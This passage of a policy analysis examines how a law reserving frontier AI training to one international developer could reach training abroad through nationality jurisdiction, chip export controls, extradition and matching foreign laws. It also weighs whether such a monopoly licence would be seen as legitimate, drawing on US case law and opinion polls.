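A company that cannot get a training licence at home can rent machines in another country, often without moving its staff. Congress could make some of that training illegal too. But American inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host government's consent, so the law would have to work through people, companies and equipment that American authorities can reach.

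### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

International law lets a state regulate almost anything on its own territory. To regulate conduct elsewhere, the state needs a recognised connection to it, and nationality is the least controversial one. The United States may regulate what its citizens, and companies formed under its laws, do anywhere in the world. A subsidiary formed in Malaysia generally counts as Malaysian for this purpose, even if an American company owns all of it.

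A state may also regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand applied American antitrust law to a cartel agreement made abroad by foreign producers, because they intended it to affect American imports and could not show that it had not done so. This principle is hard to apply to frontier training, because a model in a foreign data centre may have no effect in America until somebody uses it or loses control of it, and by then the law has failed.

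The protective principle lets a state prosecute acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as counterfeiting its currency or forging its passports. It suits dangerous training better than principles that require harm to occur first. But governments have mostly applied it to acts that nearly every country condemns, and many countries want a frontier AI industry. Universal jurisdiction, which lets any state prosecute pirates or torturers wherever they acted, needs even wider agreement. A consortium with a dozen members could not create it for AI training, though a treaty that nearly every country joined might eventually.

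### What Congress would have to write

American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank over shares they had bought in Australia. Part of the alleged fraud took place in Florida, but the Supreme Court held that American securities fraud law did not cover the purchase.

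*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps. A court first asks whether Congress clearly extended the provision abroad. If not, the court identifies the provision's "focus" and uses it to decide whether the case is domestic. *Throwback Thursday*, a commentary on the case, argues that Justice Samuel Alito included language in the opinion to influence later decisions, and that some of it did so in 2023.

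The U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) repeats the reasons for the presumption against applying U.S. laws abroad, which are that it avoids friction with other countries and that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that sold copies under its trademarks, mostly in Europe. The justices unanimously threw out the award, and five held that the conduct relevant to a provision's focus must occur in the United States.

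Under *Abitron*, prosecutors could not rely on the argument that a training ban exists to protect Americans and that a foreign run endangers them. Since *United States v. Bowman* (1922), courts have been more willing to apply criminal laws abroad when the crime is against the government itself, but a commercial training run is not obviously such a crime.

The illustrative redraft needs an explicit overseas clause. The redraft counts operations "wherever the machines are", but a court could read that as a rule for measuring a run, not for who may start one. The law should also define training to include directing it remotely. Otherwise, an engineer in San Francisco who starts a run on machines in Brazil could argue that the training happened in Brazil.

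### Following the person

The smallpox law offers one model. 18 U.S.C. § 175c(b) gives American courts jurisdiction when a US national commits the offence abroad. It also covers offences that affect American commerce, offences against Americans abroad or against US government property, and anyone who helps or conspires with a person it already covers.

The conspiracy provision could extend American jurisdiction to foreigners working abroad. If an American engineer joined an unlicensed training run in Brazil under a law with the same wording, her Brazilian manager could also fall under American jurisdiction because he had conspired with an American. A foreign developer could avoid this by hiring no Americans, but it might then have to do without some of the people it most needs.

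The word "national" is too narrow for a ban on training. It leaves out foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, who include many AI researchers, and it fits companies badly. The section of the U.S. Code on biological weapons uses one sentence to cover offences "committed by or against a national of the United States", so it has the same gap.

The rules on nuclear assistance, which rest on the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, deal with companies better. Under Part 810 of the energy regulations, anyone subject to American jurisdiction needs authorisation to take part, even indirectly, in producing fissile material abroad. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* says the rules apply wherever the work takes place and also bind subsidiaries and contractors that such a person controls. The Code of Federal Regulations makes the controlling company responsible for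 what those subsidiaries do. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by setting up a foreign subsidiary, though it might dispute whether it controls a joint venture in which it owns 40%.

Part 810 also shows how to avoid banning harmless cooperation. It gives general authorisation for many kinds of work with listed countries, such as selling reactor designs to a French company, but requires the work to be reported afterwards. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology need specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy, whatever the destination. Published information is exempt, but an expert's unpublished analysis of it may be covered. Under a similar AI rule, an American could publish a paper on training methods but could not privately advise an unlicensed foreign laboratory on using them.

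Americans may help a foreign nuclear plant in a radiological emergency, under special notification rules. A training law should have an equivalent exception, so that an American safety researcher could help a foreign laboratory shut down a dangerous system without committing a felony.

The International Developer needs its own general authorisation. If MAGIC trained its models in Singapore, it would have no reason to hold an American permit for those runs, so a strict overseas clause would criminalise the work of American scientists there.

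### Following the chips

Nvidia designs its most advanced AI chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. American export law still covers these chips because of the foreign direct product rule, which can extend American controls to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The law still applies when a chip's owner sends it to another country or, in some cases, transfers it to someone else in the same country.

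The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, also restricts people. Since October 2022 it has limited Americans' dealings related to some chips and supercomputers anywhere in the world, even when no American-controlled product is involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Within days of the 2022 rules, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. This is good evidence that restricting individuals works when their employers care about American law, but it is little evidence about other employers.

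In 2023 BIS adjusted the limits so that they would not unduly stop Americans from working for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A training law could not copy that exception, because American companies are the most likely to set up a frontier training run abroad.

#### The rule on rented chips

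For years, export law covered the chips but not their remote use. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes BIS guidance from 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in other countries.

A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of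 total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, at one data centre or across linked ones. The rule also applies when an owner starts using lawfully imported chips for such customers, even if the owner took no part in the original sale.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million units with about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips would need almost 11 years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the rate of useful work assumed earlier for an H100. A version of the rule for frontier training could set a much higher limit. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 7,900 such chips, or 127 million units, so a limit slightly below that would not affect most ordinary customers.

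Other parts of the rule would also suit a training law. A foreign data centre has to tell its chip supplier enough about how it checks its customers. If it does not, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule can cover a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company. A training law would also need to cover customers acting for someone else, or a developer could ask a friendly company to rent the machines.

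BIS might not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers over cloud services, which Congress has not passed. A company challenging the rule could cite that history, much as the power companies cited failed climate bills in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Congress should therefore put any control on rented chips in the training law. It could also act sooner through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that legislators want to attach chip restrictions to that bill, including a permanent ban on China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

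#### The rescinded rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to controlling training itself. It imposed worldwide licensing for advanced chips and also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a foreign direct product rule for models, under which weights produced abroad in data centres with controlled chips could need an American export licence. Officials would normally refuse the licence unless the destination was among a group of allies such as Japan, France or the United Kingdom.

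The US export control on model weights would have required a licence to export a model, but it would not have stopped anybody from training one. It did not cover models whose weights the developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing this control. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

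Export controls also depend on the president's priorities. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. A separate rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays it until 10 January 2027. If a training ban relied on chip controls alone, a president could loosen it by approving sales.

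### Following the product

By contrast, section 959(a) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to make or distribute certain drugs while "intending, knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that they will be unlawfully imported into the United States. Another subsection states that the section is meant to cover acts outside American territory, which is the kind of clear instruction that the presumption against extraterritoriality requires. Prosecutors used section 959 against the Mexican trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, whom Mexico extradited in 2017.

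A similar AI law could punish anyone who trained a model abroad without authority and expected Americans to use it. It would have to treat online access as importation, because a customer in Ohio can use a model whose weights never leave Brazil. Commercial developers would care about losing American customers. But the law would not cover a foreign government that trained a model only for its own army, and a system that escaped its developers' control could harm Americans even if it had no customers.

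### A subsidiary's run in a non-member country

Suppose an American company's foreign subsidiary trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a country outside the consortium. The subsidiary uses American-designed chips, and two of its engineers are American. The run would occupy about 87,000 H100s for 100 days.

No American law forbids this today. The remote-access rule does not apply, because the subsidiary's parent is American. The same November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but according to WilmerHale it exempts recipients with an American parent if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Those reports might now be the subsidiary's closest contact with American officials. The rescinded control on weights could at least have applied when the subsidiary tried to send the finished model to another country.

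The table assumes that Congress has banned such runs and has adapted one of the existing models to cover training abroad.

| | Smallpox clause | Nuclear rules | Chip controls | Drug-import clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two engineers | Covered as nationals | Covered as participants | Covered if the rule limits Americans' support | Covered if they expect Americans to use the model |
| The American parent | Covered if it helped or conspired | Responsible for a subsidiary it controls | Covered if it supplied the chips or arranged the forbidden use | Covered if it took part and expected American use |
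| The subsidiary and its foreign managers | Covered if they conspired with the engineers | Subsidiary covered while the parent controls it | Covered as holders of the chips | Covered if they expect American use |
| A foreign data-centre owner | Covered if it knowingly helped | Covered only under American control | Covered as holder of the chips | Covered if it knowingly helped |

The nuclear rules reach the parent most directly, which matters because the parent has money, offices and customers in the United States. The chip controls can act earlier than the others, since a supplier could refuse an order for 87,000 chips before training began. For the redraft, a combination of the two looks best:

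> This Act applies to training outside the United States by a United States citizen, permanent resident or company, by a foreign company controlled by any of these, and by anyone who knowingly uses chips subject to United States export controls. It does not apply to work for the International Developer under the treaty.

The reference to chips is the most aggressive part, because it would make a Brazilian who trained a model in Brazil a potential felon based on where her chips were designed. Congress might reasonably use export penalties for such people and reserve the felony for Americans and the companies they control.

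#### Extradition

The engineers would be the easiest to punish, as long as they came home. If they stayed abroad, the United States would have to request their extradition, and most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A country without a training ban would have good grounds to refuse. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, so the foreign managers might avoid extradition even if their country adopted a ban.

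When extradition requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, prosecutors can sometimes meet the requirement by charging a different crime. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request in December 2018. The case concerned sanctions on Iran that Canada did not share, but a Canadian judge allowed it to continue because the American charges were for fraud, which is a crime in both countries. Meng went home in 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors. Prosecutors might make a similar request for an AI executive who had lied to a chip supplier about a training run, but probably not for one who had told the truth.

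#### Orders that conflict

The host country could also forbid the subsidiary to obey American law. Britain passed a law in 1980 that lets ministers do this, the European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996, and China issued similar rules in 2021.

The closest precedent dates from 1982, when President Reagan barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, whose parent was in Texas, to deliver its compressors anyway. A Dutch court told another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to honour its contract, because American ownership did not make it an American company. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. A French court went further in an earlier dispute, after the US government told Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary's sale of trailers bound for China. The court put an administrator in charge of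 the subsidiary so that it could complete the sale.

A subsidiary might therefore continue a training run after its parent ordered it to stop. But blocking laws do not always protect a business from American pressure. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated its statute to forbid compliance with them. Large European companies, including Total, left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in America. An AI subsidiary that depended on its parent for new chips and software would face the same choice, while a host government could protect its own laboratory and guarantee it a customer.

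#### Chips from elsewhere

Foreign-made chips are the biggest gap in the export controls in the long run. Huawei designs AI chips in China, and Chinese factories make some of them. BIS could claim authority over those chips if the factories used American equipment, but it could hardly stop a Chinese company from delivering them to a Chinese laboratory. The controls become less useful as China's output grows, and also if smugglers move chips that nobody checks after delivery.

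### Would matching laws do better?

If the host country had the same ban, its own police could enter the data centre and shut off the power, so stopping the run would not require extraditing an engineer. Extradition would also become easier, because both countries would treat the conduct as a crime. The 2003 treaty between the United States and Britain, for example, covers only offences punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. A member country that punished illegal training only with fines could therefore become a refuge for people wanted elsewhere, even if its ban used the right compute threshold.

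#### Britain

Britain should be one of the easier countries in which to pass a matching law. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the government's AI Security Institute already tests models. ControlAI proposes turning the institute into a statutory regulator within the responsible ministry, with a board that could order developers to shut models down. It notes that the government promised such a change in its response to an official action plan on AI, and that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory.

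The government has not followed through with a bill on frontier models, and its AI update of September 2026 listed none. That leaves Alex Sobel's private bill, which has poor prospects. ControlAI's brief also has no provision for British companies that train abroad. Its compute licence would presumably cover data centres in Britain, so a London laboratory could try to avoid both licences by renting machines in a non-member country. A British single-licensee law would need a clause on overseas training as much as an American law would.

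#### China

China's existing rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public, which is too late to enforce a ban on training. Under measures in force since August 2023, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. The measures have no compute threshold and do not cover research that a company keeps to itself, so a laboratory could train a very large model for internal use without falling under them. China would have to add a licence for training and a rule on who may hold it before it could enforce a ban.

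It is harder to know whether a Chinese regulator would enforce that rule. Critics of *A Narrow Path* doubt that China could have the independent regulator the plan requires. A ministry that wanted faster progress might back a laboratory, as might a province that wanted jobs and prestige. In the early years of China's 2013 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Anhui, home of the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou, which has a cluster of cloud data centres, might have similar reasons to protect a developer.

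This is a good reason to send inspectors from outside the province, but a weaker reason to think that China could not enforce a ban at all. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. A regulator that takes orders from the leadership can act quickly when the leadership wants it to. The danger is that it would stop enforcing the ban just as quickly if the leadership decided to build its own system.

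The United States now has a milder version of China's problem, because since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss whoever runs an AI licensing agency. Both countries would therefore find it hard to satisfy a treaty that required independent regulators. China's civil nuclear industry provides a more realistic standard. Its domestic regulators work under ministries that the Communist Party controls, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some facilities under an agreement with China. An AI treaty could similarly require competent national inspectors and give international inspectors enough access to check their work, including at laboratories with powerful local allies.

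Even that arrangement would depend on China's continued interest in the treaty. While China needs foreign chips, other members can offer it access and threaten to take that access away. If it made enough advanced chips itself, the threat would lose most of its effect. The threat already has little effect on the United States, which has more chips than any other country and would lose less at first by leaving the consortium. Negotiators could offer both countries more by including early access to the developer's models and a share of its profits in the treaty.

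#### Uneven thresholds

If members ban private training above different compute thresholds, the highest threshold becomes the real limit for all of them, unless the stricter members also regulate their own companies abroad. Suppose three members set their thresholds at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A company in either of the first two countries that wants to do a 9 × 10^25 FLOP training run can rent machines in the third without moving its engineers.

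The AI chip market has already responded this way to differences in national rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened its limits on China, partly because data centres there could rent computing power to Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of that capacity belonged to Microsoft and other cloud companies with many customers, so not all of the growth came from the American rules, but it shows how much investment a permissive country can hope to attract.

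Thresholds can also diverge after members have agreed on them. If two countries start at 10^26 and only one halves its threshold every eight months, after three years the other will allow training runs about 23 times as large. The slower country may just have a busy legislature, but the delay would bring it data centres and tax revenue, which would give its politicians a reason not to catch up.

The treaty should therefore set a maximum threshold for every member and let countries choose a lower one. When the members reduce that maximum, each country should have a fixed period to change its law, and members could withhold new chips from any country that missed the deadline. Members would also need common rules for counting compute. A country that ignored fine-tuning, or counted each site separately when a training run was split across sites, could keep the agreed threshold in its law and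 still attract developers that other members had turned away.

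## Would a monopoly licence be accepted as legitimate?

If governments and companies think the licensee got its monopoly unfairly, governments will be slow to copy the training ban and companies will be quick to evade it. Supporters believe a public monopoly would be easier to defend than the present arrangement, in which a few companies make decisions that could affect everybody. Belfield sees this as a serious problem for corporate projects, because there is little to guarantee that the companies will share the benefits. An international developer would answer to several governments, and its treaty could oblige it to share what it makes.

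MAGIC would have no lawful competitor, so it could stop for as long as it needed to investigate strange behaviour in a model. A company that stops for six months to do this may lose its customers to a rival. MAGIC's advantage depends on who joins, because if China or the United States stayed out, MAGIC would still be racing that country.

Supporters can add that the exception makes the ban bearable. A total ban would deny people whatever benefits frontier AI might have brought, and many badly want some of them. In Bryson Gillette's poll of American adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% said curing diseases is a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. Under a single-licensee law, a politician could tell a patient's family that a public laboratory is working on the disease, instead of having to explain why nobody may use the most powerful tools to look for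 a cure.

### Fair procedure and public acceptance

Legitimacy can mean fair procedure, which covers who decides, whether the losers can appeal and who can end the monopoly. It can also mean that the public accepts the result. Belfield combines the two when he describes a legitimate process as one that "can be and is widely accepted as fair, appropriate or right".

A law can be properly enacted but lack public acceptance, or the reverse. Forty-six of the 48 American states ratified the constitutional amendment that banned alcohol, so its procedure was hard to fault, but millions of people kept drinking and the country repealed it in 1933. Conversely, voters who fear AI might welcome a training monopoly even if a president had granted it by decree to a favoured developer.

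The illustrative redraft does fairly well on procedure inside the United States. Congress chooses the kind of body that may qualify, a refused company can go to court, and Congress can repeal the law. People in countries outside the consortium have no such say or recourse, even though American chip controls might stop their laboratories from training.

### Why exempt anyone?

Prohibitionists reject any exception for an international consortium. They argue that if nobody knows how to control systems beyond a certain point, an international laboratory could lose control of one just as a company could. They also argue that if training just above a threshold is known to be safe, every government will want to do it for its own projects, and if nobody can be sure that it is safe, the consortium should not do it either.

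The best reply is that the risk of a training run depends on more than its size. A laboratory with no competitor has less reason to ignore a worrying test result, and careful steps past the threshold could reduce the uncertainty. This argument is persuasive for systems slightly larger than existing ones but not for superintelligence, so a single-licensee law should still ban the largest training runs outright.

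Opponents of a monopoly licence also have a political argument. People can understand a rule that something is too dangerous for anyone to build, but exempting one developer from that rule sounds like a bid for power.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partial evidence against this. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids every other member to build nuclear weapons. India has always called that discriminatory and never joined, but nearly every other country did, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so an unequal exception evidently doesn't have to destroy a ban. However, the five already had their weapons when the treaty was drafted, and they offered the others help with civilian nuclear power and a promise to pursue disarmament. Many members still complain that little disarmament followed. An AI consortium would have one advantage in making its case,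 because any state could join it and share in the exception.

### Prior restraint and official favour

Will Duffield made his charge of prior restraint against the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which would have let any company apply for a licence. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the same draft the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. Neither was writing about a law with one eligible applicant, but both would probably object to one at least as strongly.

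American courts are hostile to prior restraints on speech, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects software source code. A company might argue that a trained model deserves the same protection. But a training law limits how much computing a company may do, regardless of the model's output, and leaves its researchers free to publish their methods. The free-speech argument is stronger against a ban on releasing model weights. Under a monopoly, though, the only new top-tier weights would belong to the international developer, so that ban would mostly restrict a public body.

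Favouritism is the more serious half of the objection. Mowshowitz, who has the same worry about the 2024 draft, points out that technical rules would have to be much stricter if they replaced officials' judgment, because they would have to ensure safety even when developers look for ways around them.

A single-licensee law removes most of the licensing agency's opportunities to choose between companies, since no company can qualify. Libertarians can answer that Congress has replaced many small favours with one very large one. Supporters' best response is that the licensee would have no private owners to enrich.

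Favours could still return through the developer's purchases. It would be one of the world's largest buyers of chips and electricity, and suppliers have experience with lobbying. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed to the H200 sales to China. The developer's treaty should require it to hold open tenders and publish its large contracts. Otherwise, companies that lost the right to train could compete for political influence over who supplies the monopoly.

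### One developer and the governments behind it

Belfield admits that even his own, less exclusive proposal would concentrate power further by reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Whoever controlled that project might use it to manipulate voters, spy on opponents or overwhelm another country's defences. In the poll by Bryson Gillette, 65% of respondents said the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, as did 75% of those who knew most about what AI can already do.

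Supporters reply that power is already concentrated. By Belfield's count, only the four or five largest technology companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024, and rising costs would shrink the group even without a licensing law. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 74% of American adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies.

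Supporters also argue that several governments are harder to corrupt than one. The Manhattan Project hid part of its funding from Congress and the vice president. Belfield thinks such secrecy would be difficult in a joint project, because its members would debate the cost in public and expect to know when a large training run was starting. A leader planning a surprise attack with the project's AI would have to deceive the other members or persuade them to help.

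How well this works depends on how votes are divided among members. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. If members' votes matched those shares, the United States alone could pass any measure that needed a two-thirds majority. A treaty could cap each member's votes, as Intelsat eventually did.

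Belfield thinks the American government would consult its partners but make the final decisions itself, and that the partners could protect themselves by threatening to leave. That threat would be weaker under a monopoly, because a departing country would have no other frontier developer to turn to and might lose its supply of chips.

Rivalry among the consortium's member governments gives them a reason to stop any one of them from dominating the others, but much less reason to protect their own citizens, since every member might like better surveillance. Parliaments, courts and journalists would therefore need access to information about how governments use the models, and a log that only other governments could read would not be enough.

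### Who chose the licensee?

Excluded companies will say that Congress took their business and gave it to a body that diplomats designed. Congress can defend the procedure as fair if it votes openly on the eligibility rule, since the rule treats every company alike and compensation can cover contracts that the ban makes worthless. But the companies will have no chance to show that they would do the work better, because the law has already decided that question against them.

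States outside the consortium have a stronger grievance, because they had no vote. Abecassis and colleagues write that countries that cannot build frontier AI can either depend on foreign systems, whose owners may copy their data or threaten to cut them off, or use less AI and fall behind. At present, these countries can at least try to build their own models or choose between suppliers, but a monopoly would leave them with one supplier at the frontier.

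The usual answer is that any state may join, but the terms of membership matter as much as the right to join. A poor country cannot use that right if it cannot pay the subscription, and a country that joins ten years late must accept rules the founders wrote for themselves. Fees in proportion to national income would help with the first problem. For the second, the treaty could require a review conference after the membership had doubled, with the voting rules open to change, though the founders would probably dislike that, especially the state with most of the chips.

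### What pollsters have asked

No published poll seems to have covered whether only one international body should be allowed to train frontier AI. In the closest survey, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another answer picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

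Sargent et al. interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have meant that they would trust nobody. The question also left out the hard part, which is that everyone except the chosen operator would have to stop.

Many of the same respondents want their own country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Those more worried about Chinese leadership were also more likely to trust the US government or private firms to run advanced AI.

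Other surveys find some support for working with allies. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a nationally representative Gallup survey in which 42% of adults wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of friendly countries. Another 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies, and 14% wanted the country to work alone. Democrats favoured the broad coalition more than Republicans did, by 58% to 30%. None of these answers implies that the coalition should have a monopoly.

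Support drops when pollsters mention what Americans would have to give up for cooperation. In a spring 2026 survey, the non-profit Fathom's *AI Governance* found that 83% of Americans favoured slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. When respondents had to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control of US AI, only 49% chose coordination, while 41% chose control. The summary gives no sample size, so that lead may be less reliable than it looks. A single-licensee law would require much more of Americans than coordination would.

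Fathom also asked whom people trust to govern AI. Independent experts came first at 71%, ahead of technology companies at 61%, federal agencies at 51% and elected officials at 37%. An international developer might therefore gain acceptance more easily with scientists on its board than with ministers, although voters can remove only the ministers.

Advocates of a monopoly may want to cite the large majorities who support a pause, which is a different policy. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. After reading a description of superhuman AI, 64% thought either that nobody should ever develop it (30%) or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. About two thirds also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

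The same respondents ranked international scientific organisations first among those who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national agencies a close second. Even together, these answers do not establish support for MAGIC, because somebody who wants international scientists to judge whether a project is safe may not want them to run it, and the 30% who answered "never" would presumably oppose any licensee. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, also campaigns against building superintelligence until those conditions are met.

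Survey answers depend on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation.

There is even less evidence from outside the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, found that most people want nations to work together against common threats even if this means compromising on some national interests. This is encouraging for treaties in general, but the finding is not about AI.

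To get useful results, pollsters would need to tell people that private companies would have to stop training frontier AI, name the governments that would control the developer, and offer a total ban as an alternative. They should run the poll in several countries, because people in Brazil may see the developer as American even if people in Britain see it as international.

### Joint development without a monopoly

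Governments could create an international developer without banning its competitors. Abecassis and colleagues propose one for "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI research and computing capacity but too little of either to compete alone. The United States and China would not be members. The main argument for sharing a developer is cost. The hardware and electricity for a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and would cost $6.6 billion by 2028 if past trends continue. The cost of the computing cluster used for the run would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period.

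The partnership would have a few core sites. Members could contribute money, chips, data or researchers, and countries that did not want full membership could join as research partners. Members would share research findings and the right to use the models. Abecassis and colleagues think that partners with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from others.

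No company or country would lose its right to train, so who chose the licensee matters much less. But the partnership would add another competitor at the frontier. Its proponents present falling behind as the main danger and want governments to move fast. They hope that a responsible project would attract the best researchers and so encourage better behaviour elsewhere. It might, but it could not make anyone else slow down.

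Belfield's partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies is closer to a monopoly. He ranks it above purely private and purely national projects for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, so it could not claim to be open to every state. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States has first access to the most advanced capabilities.

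Belfield would not ban private developers from frontier training, but once the partnership was working well, manufacturers could sell their newest chips to it first, and eventually to nobody else. Companies could then build smaller models or join the project.

That might feel gentler than a single-licensee law, but the procedure would be worse. A company that could not buy chips would have no licence refusal to appeal, and possibly no statute to challenge. Voters might never learn exactly when a preference had become a monopoly. If governments intend to exclude every other developer, doing so openly in law is fairer to those developers.

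### What safeguards could and could not fix

Drafters could try to answer the objections by requiring reasons that a court can review, setting expiry dates and opening membership to every state. The table compares the effects of these safeguards and an outright prohibition.

| Objection | Reviewable reasons | Expiry dates | Open membership | Outright prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should cross the line | No help | Little help | No help | Avoids it |
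| Prior restraint | Some help | Some help | No help | Makes it worse |
| Official favour | Considerable help | Some help | Little help | Mostly avoids it |
| Concentrated power | Little help | Considerable help | Helps states more than citizens | Avoids a public monopoly, but leaves existing models with their owners |
| Who chose the licensee? | Helps companies | Some help | Considerable help for states | Avoids it |

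Judicial review offers little protection if the law tells judges to defer to the agency. Under the 2024 draft, if a rule tightened a definition or scoring criterion, a court could weaken it only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Mowshowitz is uneasy about this clause but finds it reasonably narrow. But a company could rarely prove that a change posed no major risk, so judges should have more freedom when deciding whether an applicant qualifies or a model falls within the ban. The strict standard would be easier to justify for a short emergency order.

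Expiry dates help most if they apply to the licence and leave the ban in place. Suppose the developer's right to train lapsed every five years unless Congress renewed it. Companies would gain nothing by blocking the vote, because the ban would remain. The developer would have to persuade legislators that it had used its power well. But a large member country could threaten not to renew the licence whenever it wanted a concession from the others, so the treaty should let the developer move its work to another member country.

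A monopoly licence will not satisfy someone who thinks the training should never happen. An outright ban would meet that objection, and the government would not have to defend its choice of licensee. But companies would still ask who set the limit and why their work had to stop. Under a ban, people who hoped for new medicines would also have no public laboratory to turn to, and the firms that already owned the most capable models would keep them.
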